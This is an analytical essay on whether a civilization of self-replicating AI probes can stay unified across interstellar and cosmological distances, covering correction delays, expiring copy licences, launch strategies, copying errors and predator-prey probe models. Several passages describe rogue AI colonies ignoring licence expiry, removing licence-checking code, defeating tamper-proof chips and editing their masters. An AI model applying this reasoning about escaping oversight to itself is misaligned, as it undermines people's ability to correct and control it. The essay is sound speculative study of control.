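| 0.1*c* | 111 | 11 light-years |
| 0.5*c* | 200 | 100 light-years |
| 0.9*c* | 1,000 | 900 light-years |
| 0.99*c* | 10,000 | 9,900 light-years |

The frontier's average speed must include stops, which let a correction from the centre catch up much sooner. If ships fly at 0.99*c* but each colony takes a century to build the next ship, and the stars they visit are 10 light-years apart, the frontier averages only about 0.09*c*. A correction sent in year 100 catches it around year 110. The bottom row describes a frontier that hardly ever stops.

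Every colony founded before the correction passes starts with the faulty master. If settlement spreads at speed *v* and the centre sends the correction in year *T*, a colony at distance *d* begins in year *d*/*v* and receives the correction in year *T* + *d*/*c*. With *v* at half the speed of light and *T* = 100, a colony 20 light-years out starts in year 40 and runs the faulty master until year 120. One 80 light-years out starts in year 160 and is corrected in year 180. The outer colonies have less time to do damage, but there are far more of them. At 0.99*c*, the radius of the faulty region grows from 100 light-years to 9,900. Even with the thinness of the galaxy's disc taken into account, the region's volume is tens of thousands of times larger.

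Repairing a colony's master changes only the copies made from then on, so the colony must also find and replace the instances already at work. Some of these instances will have designed factories or written laws with the fault built in. If the colony has edited its master to work around the problem, a patch written for the original could make matters worse. The centre could avoid that by sending a complete new master, but the colony would then lose all its own improvements.

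Some faults would also affect how the colony responds to the correction. AIs may reject the repair if the fault makes them too suspicious of messages from the centre, but if it makes them too trusting, they will install the repair along with anything else that claims to come from there. The centre can sign its messages cryptographically, but the colony checks the signatures using AIs made from the faulty master.

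Updates sent at regular intervals reach a receding frontier at longer intervals. Messages sent one year apart arrive two years apart, in home time, at a frontier moving at half the speed of light, and a century apart at one moving at 0.99*c*. Clocks on ships at 0.99*c* run slow relative to those at home, so their crews would count about 14 years between updates. If the first repair turns out to be wrong, a second sent as soon as the error is discovered will still arrive long after the first.

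### Authority that expires

A correction works only if the colony accepts it, so the centre might do better to grant copy authority for a limited time. Each colony would make copies only while it held a current licence, a signed message with an end date. If a colony turned against the centre, the centre would stop sending it licences, and the colony would have to stop making copies when its last one expired.

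Suppose a colony at distance *d* goes rogue in year 0. The news takes *d*/*c* years to reach the centre, which then stops sending licences. Those already on their way keep arriving until 2*d*/*c* years after the revolt. A colony 1,000 light-years away would therefore receive licences for another 2,000 years, and could use the last one for whatever time it still had to run.

Shorter licences don't solve this problem. To work without interruption, a loyal colony needs a licence valid in year 1,999, which the centre has to send by year 999. News of a revolt in year 0 doesn't reach the centre until year 1,000. The centre could deliberately leave gaps between licences, but then loyal colonies would have to stop too. The 2,000-year figure also assumes that somebody reports the revolt immediately, whereas the rogue colony could keep sending reassuring reports indefinitely.

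The colony can grow and spread in the meantime. If its population doubles once a century, it will be about a million times larger after 2,000 years. Probes it launched at half the speed of light on the first day would be 1,000 light-years further out.

The scheme harms loyal colonies whenever a message goes missing. Gilbert and Lynch describe a simple remedy for a machine that has requested a value from a central computer. If no reply arrives within twice the travel time plus a little for processing, the machine assumes the message was lost and uses the best value it has. A colony waiting for a licence can't do this, because the scheme requires it to stop if no new licence arrives. On Mars, where the Sun disrupts radio contact for two to three weeks at a time, a one-week licence would halt every loyal copying plant at each blackout. The centre can make licences last longer than any likely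 interruption, but a colony that has rebelled also gets the extra time.

If the centre were destroyed, every colony that respected its licence's expiry would stop making copies. Colonies that ignored it would keep growing and eventually make up most of the civilization. The expiry rule would therefore select for disobedient AIs, even though the master copy was supposed to prevent selection among AIs.

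A colony that controls its own hardware can ignore its licence's end date. Cryptography can stop the colony from forging a licence, but the colony can still remove the instruction that checks for one. The centre could put the check inside a sealed chip that destroys itself when someone tampers with it, but the colony would have 2,000 years to study the chip and could also build computers without one. The expiry would bind the colony only if it needed something it couldn't make, or if someone there enforced the rule. An AI could enforce it, although the AI's own instructions would need updating over the same distance.

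### Updates that never arrive

An update sent to a colony that stays put within the Milky Way will eventually arrive if the signal is strong enough. Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours together, so masters in those galaxies could also stay in touch. Galaxies beyond this group are moving away as the universe expands. An update sent to a distant one may never arrive, because the expansion is speeding up and the space the signal has to cross keeps growing while it travels.

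On current measurements, a signal sent today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 billion light-years away. Nearer galaxies outside our own group will eventually become unreachable too. If a galaxy is now *D* billion light-years away, the last chance to send it a signal comes in roughly 17 × ln(16/*D*) billion years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a galaxy now 1 billion light-years away, that is nearly 50 billion years from now.

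Two-way communication has half the range of one-way messages, because a question and its answer must both cross before expansion puts the two places out of reach of each other. Past about 8 billion light-years, a galaxy still within one-way range could receive a question sent today, but its answer would never get back. The centre could keep sending corrections to a colony there without ever learning whether they had worked.

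Updates sent yearly would reach a colony in such a galaxy at longer and longer intervals, each signal fainter and more stretched than the last. The intervals would keep growing without a visible break in the link, so the colony could never be sure that it had received the final update. If its copying licences expired, its keepers would have to stop making copies and wait for a renewal that might never come, unless the centre had given them permanent authority to copy while its signals could still reach them.

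## Launching every probe from the home system

A colony that may never hear from home again needs a good master copy from the start. The centre could ensure this by building each colony's first probe itself. Most ideas about settling space instead follow the pattern of European exploration, in which ships settle the nearest places, the settlers build more ships, and the farthest colony gets a copy of a copy of a copy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out a different plan, in which self-replicating probes fly straight from the home system to every galaxy within reach.

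"Eternity in Six Hours" was written to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens, by showing that aliens from millions of other galaxies could have reached us too. Its plan also gives the colonies a very short line of descent from the original master, although keeping copies alike was not the goal.

### Taking Mercury apart

The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built with material from Mercury. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use the power to dig up rock, turn it into collectors and launch them into orbit. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury, which would speed up the digging. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for each load of material to become working collectors, and assume that half the planet is usable. On those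 figures, the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

Armstrong (2018), in *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, guessed that the job would really take 15 years or less, and that a large asteroid might do instead of a planet. The exact figures hardly matter as long as the machines can build more of themselves without parts from Earth. If they can't, their growth stops being exponential and they probably won't dismantle Mercury.

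The swarm would power coilguns, long rows of electromagnets that accelerate a probe without touching it, so the probe wouldn't have to carry fuel for launch. A rocket has to accelerate its own fuel, so the mass it needs grows exponentially with the speed it must reach. The probe would still face this problem when it arrives, because it has to carry a rocket to brake.

In the main version of the plan, the replicator, the part that survives the landing, weighs only 30 grams, including its AI. Armstrong and Sandberg defend this by pointing to acorns, which can weigh as little as a gram and build something enormous. As an upper limit on the replicator's mass, they use a 500-tonne design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. The replicator would land on an asteroid, build a swarm around the local star and launch probes to the other stars of its galaxy.

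| Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Speed | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 0.5*c* | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 0.8*c* | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 0.99*c* | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

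The masses are for the 30-gram replicator, and the launch times assume that the swarm does nothing else. The spare probes allow for losses to dust, since at 0.99*c* a grain weighing little more than a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of an exploding grenade.

The argument depends heavily on the replicator being small. In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg said that if the fusion engine performed 45 percent worse, launching the 500-tonne version would take a billion years. He thought critics should look for limits on engine efficiency or payload size. But he hoped that magnetic sails, which brake by pushing against the thin gas between stars, could replace much of the fuel.

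### Counting the generations

If a frontier advances by hops of length *h*, it takes about *D*/*h* generations to cross a distance *D*. Crossing 50,000 light-years, half the width of the Milky Way, in hops of 10 light-years takes 5,000 generations, and each colony gets its master copy from the colony before it. If the home system instead launches a probe directly to each star, every colony is one generation from home.

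The route probes take hardly affects predictions of where they end up. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models the spread of probes through the universe as a set of growing spheres, and points out that a sphere can represent either a literal wave of expansion or a dense enough set of directed probes. In such a model both reach a distant galaxy at the same moment, but the wave may bring a master thousands of generations removed from the original, while a directed probe may bring one copied only once.

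Reaching every star in another galaxy takes two generations if the home system launches directly to the galaxy and the first colony there launches directly to each star. If the first colony in Andromeda spread by 10-light-year hops instead, it would reintroduce thousands of generations. Armstrong and Sandberg expect it to launch directly, as the home system did, so that two or three generations cover nearly every star.

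Dust could force more stops. Sandberg told MIRI that it can be a few million times denser inside a galaxy than outside, which would cut the safe range of an unshielded probe to about 1,000 parsecs, or 3,300 light-years. The number of spares needed grows exponentially with distance, so the centre would have to launch more than four million unshielded probes to get one across 50,000 light-years. Stopping every 3,000 light-years would take far fewer probes and would make 17 generations. Sandberg thinks good shielding could solve the problem, and suggests probes might also fly above the galaxy's disc, where there is less dust. For launches to other galaxies, he and Armstrong would accept a staging point or two outside the Milky Way.

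| Route to the furthest colony | Generations |
|---|---|
| 10-light-year hops across 50,000 light-years | 5,000 |
| 3,000-light-year hops across the same distance | 17 |
| Home to a staging point, to a galaxy, to each star | 3 |
| Home to a galaxy, to each star | 2 |
| Home to each star | 1 |

A single generation of probes might even be enough to cover the whole reachable universe. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculates that one solar system could send several million kilograms to each of some 10²² stars at about 96 percent of the speed of light if all its mass, including its sun, were converted perfectly into probes and energy.

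Fewer stops can also mean a smaller civilization. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light would get 86 percent further if it stopped every billion years to accelerate again, which corresponds to more than six times the volume. But each stop adds a generation if a colony there builds a new probe.

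### What a short line of descent protects

Launching every probe from the home system mainly protects against accumulated copying errors. If one copying in a thousand lets a heritable error through, a master that has passed through 5,000 generations has less than a 1 percent chance of arriving unaltered, compared with 99.8 percent after two generations. The centre can also compare every probe with the original before launch, with no light delay, which nobody can do for a probe that a colony builds 40,000 light-years away.

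The risk also depends on which colonies are copied from which. In a chain of hops, an early error passes to every colony further along, while a bad copy launched directly from the home system spoils only one colony. The two-stage plan is riskier than its low count suggests, because an error in the probe that founds a galaxy's first colony can pass to a hundred billion stars.

A perfect copying process would put any fault in the original master into every probe. In the quickest versions of the plan, the last probe leaves within hours of the first, so no colony can report a problem before the others launch. The centre could still send a correction, because light outruns the probes. For Andromeda, it would have about 25,000 years to find the fault and get a correction there first if the probe flies at 0.99*c*, and 2.5 million years if it flies at half the speed of light. But a dormant 30-gram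 replicator is unlikely to have an adequate antenna, so the centre would have to keep repeating the message until the colony had built one. Even then, the fault might make the colony ignore the correction.

The centre could also launch slowly and learn from the early colonies. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a programme that sends one probe to each of about 10,000 stars within 100 light-years, at roughly one a year. At a tenth of the speed of light, a report from a colony 50 light-years away could arrive 550 years after launch, and the centre could repair the master for the thousands of probes still to come. The first and last colonies would then start from versions of the master up to 10,000 years apart, even though each was one generation from home. The 500-tonne replicators raise the same difficulty, since launching them takes from 938 to 11,400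 years. The centre has to choose between testing the master in early colonies and starting every colony from the same version.

Launching every probe from the home system doesn't control what a colony does after the probe lands. The replicator has to make everything the colony needs, including more AIs, so each replicator carries a local master and the authority to copy from it. In the antimatter version, the centre builds 165 billion probes, but the colonies have to build enough for nearly all the stars in billions of galaxies, so most of the copying happens far from home. The centre only ensures that each colony's first master is one or two steps from the original.

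A colony also keeps copying its stored master after its last probe has left. If it renews the master once a century, it makes 10,000 copies in a million years, twice as many as the whole chain of 10-light-year hops. Good error checking could keep those copies identical, but it can't stop the colony from deliberately editing them. Colonies founded by hopping would face the same risk, so direct launch gives a colony a better first copy but doesn't make later changes any less likely.

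Armstrong and Sandberg also conclude that the whole project would be easier to control centrally. Hanson had argued that settlers who spread by short jumps would evolve towards expanding as fast as possible, whatever they wasted on the way, but two generations leave little room for that. Their conclusion is reasonable if control means choosing what the probes carry, but not if it means supervising them. At 0.99*c* the furthest targets are about 13 billion light-years away, and two-way contact ends at about 8 billion, so probes sent to roughly four-fifths of the galaxies could never report their arrival to the centre. Armstrong treated the matter as unsettled in 2018, when he said that if the universe turns out to be empty, the problem is how to stop the different branches of humanity from breaking apart.

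### Probes that copy themselves on the way

Armstrong and Sandberg's probes are inert for almost the entire journey. In a rival design, the probe would use that time to gather gas and dust and build copies of itself, so that it arrived as a swarm wide enough to settle a whole galaxy at once. An inert probe has to land first and then send its descendants out across the galaxy, which takes tens of thousands of years.

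The delay could let a later launch claim most of the galaxy. If the inert probe has a 10,000-year head start and everything flies at 0.99*c*, its descendants can spread at most 10,000 light-years from the landing site before the swarm arrives. In a disc-shaped galaxy 100,000 light-years across, with the landing site at the center, they would hold at most 4 percent of the area, and the swarm would take the rest.

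That result assumes that the galaxy is face-on to the swarm, so the swarm reaches all of it at the same time. If the disc is edge-on, the swarm needs about 100,000 years to cross it. An inert probe that landed on the near side could send its descendants ahead of the swarm, and they would reach more than 70 percent of the disc first. The centre could also do better in the face-on case by using its spare probes. It launches 40 probes per galaxy at this speed, and most of them should survive a trip of less than a billion light-years. If 40 landing sites were spread evenly over the disc, nearly every star would be within 10,000 light-years of one, leaving little for the swarm. The objection is stronger for the most distant galaxies, where perhaps one probe in 40 arrives.

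Building in flight is also difficult, because scooping up stationary gas slows the probe. At 0.99*c*, even an engine that turned matter perfectly into a beam of light would have to burn about 930 grams of every kilogram collected just to regain the lost speed. A probe with a front of one square centimetre, the size Armstrong and Sandberg assume, would also sweep up less than a milligram of gas in a billion light-years. A giant scoop would gather more, but Sandberg told MIRI that ramjets, which would run on gas collected this way, are infeasible by most calculations unless the scoop and the reactor are extremely good. The probe could stop at a galaxy now and then to collect material, but it would then be travelling in hops again.

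Even if the swarm worked, it would give up the short line of descent, because its members would copy themselves throughout the flight. Part of the design's appeal is that they could think and invent on the way. A journey of 100 million light-years at 0.99*c* would last about 14 million years by their slowed clocks, so each galaxy would receive a society with its own long history. An inert probe would arrive with the same master copy it left with, if that copy survived the radiation.

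A few tens of thousands of years matter to a civilization with billions of years ahead of it only if somebody else is trying to get there first. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is poorly suited to such a race. Sandberg says that it was an existence proof and that they never optimized it for speed.

### One hand on the launcher

If two groups at home launch probes copied from different masters, the civilization is divided from the first day, even if every colony is only one generation from home. The plan produces a single family of colonies only if one actor controls all the launches.

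Armstrong and Sandberg begin by assuming this problem away, supposing that humanity has a collective desire to colonize the universe. They joke about a "President of the Solar System" who tells everyone to switch off their virtual reality for six hours. But the project takes so little energy that no president is needed. Launching an antimatter probe takes about as much energy as the swarm produces in 50 billionths of a second, so a faction with a billionth of the swarm could launch one every 50 seconds.

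Armstrong and Sandberg name several groups that might want to launch their own probes. Some utilitarians would like to spread value across the universe, some religious groups might have their own reasons to go, and criminals or persecuted minorities might want to get away. A few fast probes aimed at galaxies near the edge of the reachable universe could escape for good, because it would be too late to catch them by the time anybody worked out where they had gone. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that the dominant group's best answer is to get everywhere first and leave "police probes" behind. Launching takes so few resources that the centre can do all of it, but this also makes it hard to stop anybody else from launching.

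The home system could plan the whole colonization without launching every probe itself. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) gives an algorithm for making the full plan before the first probe leaves, with the colonies building the later probes. Starting near the middle of the Milky Way and travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, the probes would fill the galaxy in about 500,000 years if stops took little time. The colonies would have to follow the plan for all of that time, whereas a dormant probe launched directly from the home system has no chance to disobey until it lands.

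A colony that builds a swarm to reach the stars of its own galaxy can use the same swarm to launch probes to other galaxies, carrying whatever master copy it has by then. Colonies would therefore have to follow any launch restrictions in billions of places that the centre can't supervise. Sandberg warns that the ability to enforce coordination disappears over large distances, so any ground rules have to be in place before the colonies lose contact.

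## Copying errors and altered probes

Even a colony that intends to follow every rule has to build its next probe from local rock, with tools that wear out. It must copy both the stored master file and the machinery that reads the file and carries out its instructions. Since the 1980s, scientists have argued about whether copying errors would stop self-replicating probes from filling the galaxy, and most of them wanted to explain why nobody has seen an alien probe. They dismissed some processes because plenty of probes would survive them, but some of those processes could still break up a civilization.

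### Machines that build worse machines

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, locates the danger in the machinery that probes use to copy themselves. A von Neumann probe is a self-replicating probe, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. Kowald took the idea from cell biology. Cells make their proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines that are partly protein, so ribosomes make parts for other ribosomes. A slightly defective ribosome makes more mistakes, including in the parts of new ribosomes, and those ribosomes then make even more. Biologists worried that this could escalate until the cell stopped working, which they called error catastrophe.

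Whether it does run away depends on how strongly one generation's faults add to the next. In the simplest version, *e*ₙ is the share of faulty parts in generation *n*. Each generation adds new faults, *a*, and also passes on *b* times the faults it inherited:

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *a* + *b* × *e*ₙ

If *b* is below 1, the share of faulty parts levels off at *a*/(1 − *b*). With *a* at 1 percent and *b* at 0.5, it settles at 2 percent. With the same *a* and *b* at 1.1, more than half the parts are faulty within 20 generations. Living cells normally keep *b* below 1, which is why they can go on dividing.

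A probe faces the same problem with its lathes, welders and assembly robots. Kowald stresses that they could deteriorate "without a single bit being changed" in its computers. He admits that nobody knows enough about self-replicating machines to model them realistically, so he offers a toy model. A probe of generation *n* works at a fraction *S* of its original quality and takes *T* years to build the next one:

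*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *D*)

*q* is the share of quality that survives each copying, *D* is the quality level at which a probe can no longer copy itself, and *k* sets the overall pace. Kowald chose *q* = 0.95, *D* = 0.1 and *k* = 425, so the first copy takes 500 years. The probes fly at a hundredth of the speed of light between stars 5 light-years apart, so each hop takes another 500 years. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but need 114,000 for the next 100. Quality drops below 0.1 at generation 45, which ends the expansion about 225 light-years from home. Perfect probes would cover that distance in 45,000 years.

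The 5 percent loss is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. Keeping Kowald's other figures gives these limits:

| Quality lost per generation | Generations before breakdown | Limit of the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 45 | 225 light-years |
| 1 percent | about 230 | about 1,150 light-years |
| 0.1 percent | about 2,300 | about 11,500 light-years |
| 0.01 percent | about 23,000 | about 115,000 light-years |

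The last row covers enough generations to cross the whole galaxy. If a civilization launched every probe from home, even the 5 percent loss per generation would matter little, because its machines would still work at 86 percent of their original quality after three generations.

The toy model also has no threshold, so any *q* below 1 ends in breakdown. It therefore illustrates an error catastrophe without showing that one would happen. Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe that copied itself indefinitely. His main argument is that no civilization would want to, because its members don't live forever and its resources are limited.

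Kowald imagines that self-replicating probes would grow out of mining robots and automated outposts around nearby stars. The nearest stars would be worth visiting for science and for early warning of an attack, but more distant ones would matter less. Even a perfect probe would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away. Some animals on Earth live for one or two centuries. Kowald guesses that people who had abolished ageing would live about 1,000 years before an accident or disease killed them, and he puts the upper limit for any alien at a few millennia. Such people would prefer quick results nearby to a probe that still worked after a million years.

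That preference affects the design. A very inaccurate probe never finishes a copy, while a very accurate one is slow because it rejects many parts and has to build the equipment to inspect them. The fastest design is somewhere in between, and Kowald places it below the threshold, so the machines deteriorate. Designers might accept a slower probe to get more generations out of it, but he thinks they still would not choose a design that could be copied indefinitely.

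This is the weakest step, because Kowald draws the curve without calculating it. If accurate tools saved time, by wasting less material or needing fewer repairs, the quickest design might be accurate enough to last. The argument from lifespans is also less convincing for AIs, which don't have to age. Unlike Kowald's aliens, a civilization that wanted to last a million years would have a reason to spend extra time on accuracy.

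Even if he is right, this kind of failure does little harm to unity. Lines of probes that deteriorate die out, leaving a civilization small enough for a message from the centre to reach its edge in 225 years.

### Keeping the machinery accurate

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, thinks engineers could prevent the breakdown. Ellery, who is developing self-replicating machines for the Moon at Carleton University in Canada, proposes several layers of error-correcting code, a cap on the number of generations, and careful measurement and calibration. He says the first two would eliminate any error catastrophe. But error-correcting codes protect the stored program, which stays intact in Kowald's account. A cap would only stop the copying before the probes got too bad. Careful measurement and calibration would address the problem Kowald describes,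 but Ellery gives them only one sentence.

Calibration works because a machine doesn't have to inherit its accuracy from the machine that built it. From 1960 to 1983 the metre was defined as a certain number of wavelengths of light from krypton-86, which gives off the same light at every star. A colony could measure its tools against that light, however worn its parent's tools were. Engineers can also make a flat surface without copying one, by scraping three metal plates against one another in pairs. Two plates can fit together if one bulges and the other is hollow, but all three pairs fit only if every plate is flat. Methods like these reduce *b* in the equation, because a generation that can detect its inherited faults can remove them.

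Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, doubts that a probe could make even one copy of itself. Marinko, who comes from industrial process engineering, complains that most discussions dismiss the hardest part, mining local material and building a copy, in a single phrase. On Earth, people concentrate ores with the help of gravity, water and air, none of which an asteroid offers in useful amounts. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, and making those linings takes a furnace. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a replicating factory could make 90 to 96 percent of its own components and would receive the rest from home. According to Marinko, the missing few percent are the most difficult items, such as computer chips, sensors, precision bearings and wire insulation. A probe would also have to survive a journey of tens of thousands of years, while the longest-running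 spacecraft, the Voyager probes, have operated for roughly 50.

Readers of the article responded to some of Marinko's doubts. They said that certain asteroids are already nickel-iron metal, that others contain plenty of carbon compounds, and that glass could insulate wires. Several pointed out that living things copy themselves without furnaces. Nobody produced what he had asked for, a worked-out process for turning asteroid material into finished machine parts with no supplies from Earth. But his doubts are mostly about present-day technology, and a civilization able to send probes between stars may have solved problems we can't.

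If Marinko is right about the last few percent, this is rather good for unity. Suppose a 100-tonne replicator can make 96 percent of itself. Every new one then needs 4 tonnes of chips and bearings from home, which can't be sent by radio. A colony could edit its master however it liked, but it couldn't build many new minds to run the edited version without the centre's help. Like the East India Company's merchants, who depended on London, it would have a lot to lose if it were cut off. Growth would be slow, however, since at a tenth of the speed of light a shipment takes 1,000 years to reach a colony 100 light-years away. The centre would lose its hold as soon as one colony learned to make chips.

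### Damage to the stored master

A fault in the machinery can change what an AI does. If a colony's thermometers read five degrees too low, the colony will run its reactors too hot, even though its master copy specifies the right limit. Replacing the thermometers fixes the problem. An altered master copy is more serious because every later copy inherits the change, and the colony could keep working normally while pursuing different aims.

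A file is much easier to protect than a lathe. A colony can store five copies of its master and take a majority vote on each bit. If one bit in a million is wrong in each copy, independently of the others, the vote has a better than 99.99% chance of restoring a one-terabyte master perfectly. The colony can then check the result with a hash, a type of checksum designed to be unpredictable.

A 256-bit hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. A randomly damaged file therefore has about a 10⁻⁷⁷ chance of producing the right hash and passing the check. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimates that exploring the galaxy takes roughly one replication per star, or 10¹¹ in all. Even if every one of those copies came out damaged, the chance that any of them would get through is

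10¹¹ × 10⁻⁷⁷ = 10⁻⁶⁶.

Even if each colony checked its master once a year for ten billion years and found new damage every time, the chance of any check missing the damage would be only 10⁻⁵⁶. So it is easy to avoid the one-in-a-thousand error rate that would spoil a long chain of hops.

The calculation assumes that the damage is random, not made by an editor who can also replace the hash. It also assumes that the colony has the correct hash, preferably from somewhere other than the damaged file, and that it checks every copy and discards those that fail. A hash detects damage but does not repair it, so a colony whose stored copies are all damaged will know that it has no good master but will have to get one from elsewhere.

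The assumption most likely to fail by accident is that the checker works. Suppose one checking circuit in a billion has a defect that makes it approve everything. Among 10¹¹ colonies, about 100 would have a useless checker. If one file in a thousand arrives damaged, the chance that at least one of those 100 colonies accepts a bad master is about 10 percent, some 65 orders of magnitude higher than the 10⁻⁶⁶ for the hash alone. Several checkers of different designs would lower that chance, as long as they didn't share a fault. Since random changes to the file are so unlikely to get past a working checker, it makes more sense to worry about the equipment and whoever controls it.

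Wiley also compares copying errors in probes with cancer. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of replications in his estimate, and many people never get a malignant tumour. Engineers with foresight should do better than evolution at preventing such errors. The comparison is reassuring about accidental changes but doesn't cover deliberate ones, because a cell can't study its own DNA and decide to improve it.

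### A limit on generations

Our cells have another defence in telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes, which get shorter each time a cell divides. After about 50 divisions they are too short and the cell stops dividing. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) describes a mechanical version. Each machine has a row of blank memory cells attached to its program and must physically remove one before it makes a copy. The offspring receives the shortened row, and when no memory cells are left, that line of machines can't reproduce. Ellery prefers removing hardware to lowering a number in software, because a number is easier to change.

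If every machine survives and produces *r* offspring in each generation, the population after *i* generations is

*P* = (1 + *r*)ⁱ.

If each machine makes two offspring per generation, there are about 1.6 million machines after 13 generations and about 280 billion after 24. Ellery gives a figure of 424 billion for 24 generations and considers that enough to colonize the galaxy.

That is enough machines, but they may not get far. With hops of 10 light-years, 24 generations reach only 240 light-years from home, a region with a few hundred thousand stars. Crossing 50,000 light-years in 24 generations would take hops of more than 2,000 light-years. A cap on generations therefore suits a civilization that sends its probes a long way at a time. A civilization that settles the nearest star first would have to allow thousands of generations, and a cap that high would hardly limit the population.

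Ellery also suggests storing the program in core rope memory, used on the Apollo missions, in which the path of each wire through or around a magnetic ring permanently fixes a bit. Radiation can't easily alter the program, but the centre can't alter it remotely either, so it would have no way to send a repair. At the density Ellery gives, 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, a one-terabyte master would fill more than 3 million cubic metres, which is more than the volume of the Great Pyramid. The design makes sense for a simple machine with a fixed set of instructions, but a colony of AIs would need something denser.

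A counter can fail too, and Ellery warns that counters are "vulnerable to cancerous runaway". Most cancers switch on an enzyme that rebuilds the telomeres, and another 10 to 15 percent lengthen them by a different method. If one probe lost its counter, its descendants would go on multiplying after all the others had stopped. Expiring copying licences have the same problem, because only the colonies that obeyed them would stop growing. An intelligent colony could also extend its counter deliberately, because if it can build a whole probe, it can presumably build a new row of memory cells.

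In *To evolve or not to evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019), Ellery considered cutting off supplies instead. A lunar factory that depends on a central store of some essential material will stop if its owners close the store. He doesn't think this would work for interstellar probes, which use whatever materials they find. Marinko's chips and bearings might be an exception. One of his readers suggested that delicate electronics could limit how many times a probe can copy itself, and a probe that ran out of chips couldn't remove that limit by editing anything. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) expect a similar limit anyway, because replicators will probably wear out after a finite number of copies.

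### Probes that prey on probes

A probe that needs refined metal and working parts can find both in another probe. In a review of astrobiology, Chyba and Hand (2005) asked why self-replicating, evolving machines should not start to prey on one another, as animals do, an idea they credited to the biologist S. R. Palumbi. If they did, a food chain would form, the population would grow more slowly, and the probes would take longer to spread through the galaxy. Chyba and Hand gave the idea a single paragraph and did not model it, because they doubted that anyone could choose the numbers for a model with confidence.

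Wiley replied that predatory probes, unlike predators in nature, usually couldn't catch their prey. A probe can't easily chase another between the stars, so any attack has to happen in a planetary system. The original probes keep moving outward to new systems as fast as they can, and the predators don't gain on them because they also have to stop and build copies.

The geometry supports Wiley as long as the originals and predators spread equally fast. Suppose the originals spread from home in a circle at speed *v*, and a predator appears at the edge when the circle has radius *r*. At time *t* the originals' circle has radius *vt*, and the predators' circle, centred on their starting point, has radius *vt* − *r*. The predators' circle lies inside the originals' circle and touches it at only one point, straight out from home through the predators' starting point. Predators that arise at the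 edge may keep the originals out of the region beyond, which Wiley calls a predator shadow. If enough predators arose independently all around the edge, they could shut the originals in, but he thinks good error checking makes that many mutations unlikely.

Wiley also considers faster predators, and says that they could overtake the originals in only one direction. But given enough room, any lasting speed advantage would let the predators surround the originals completely. If predators spread 10 percent faster and start 1,000 light-years from the originals' home, their circle will enclose the originals' circle by the time the originals' frontier has gone 21,000 light-years.

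Outrunning predators saves only the frontier, which is not enough for a civilization that wants to stay united. The home system and the older colonies can't move, so predators spreading inward would reach them. The surviving originals might stay loyal to the centre and continue outward for millions of years after it was destroyed.

In 2019 the astronomer Duncan Forgan tested the idea with simulations. He used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists apply to animals such as rabbits and foxes. With *x* for the number of originals, the prey, and *y* for the number of predators, they are

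d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y*.

The original probes are the prey. They multiply at rate α and are lost to predators at a rate that depends on β. The predators increase by eating prey, at a rate that depends on δ, and die off at rate γ. When predators become common, they eat most of the prey and then starve, which lets the prey recover and the cycle repeat. Forgan connected many stars in a network and let both kinds of probe move between them. The prey survived in numbers too large for predation to explain why we haven't seen any probes.

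Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought that Forgan had left out something important. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a predatory probe can still mine an asteroid. They added one term for that and another for mutation:

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + *Ay* + *Bx*

*A* is the rate at which the altered probes multiply using ordinary resources, and *B* is the rate at which originals turn into altered probes. In the main example, α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, *A* = 0.95 and *B* = 0.01. With 300 of each kind at the start, the originals quickly die out and the altered probes multiply without limit.

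This happens because altered probes grow at a rate of at least *A* − γ, or 0.75, even if they never catch anything. The originals decline when *y* exceeds (α − *B*)/β, or about 2. Nothing stops *y* from growing, so it passes 2 and stays above it. The result holds whenever *A* is greater than γ, even if *B* is zero, so a single mutation at the start is enough.

Ellery, by contrast, says that the predator-prey models produce oscillating populations rather than extinction, which is true of the original equations but not of these versions. The disagreement is over whether the altered probes can still mine for themselves. Chen and colleagues expect that they usually could, because a mutation that makes a probe attack its relatives is unlikely to also remove its ability to mine.

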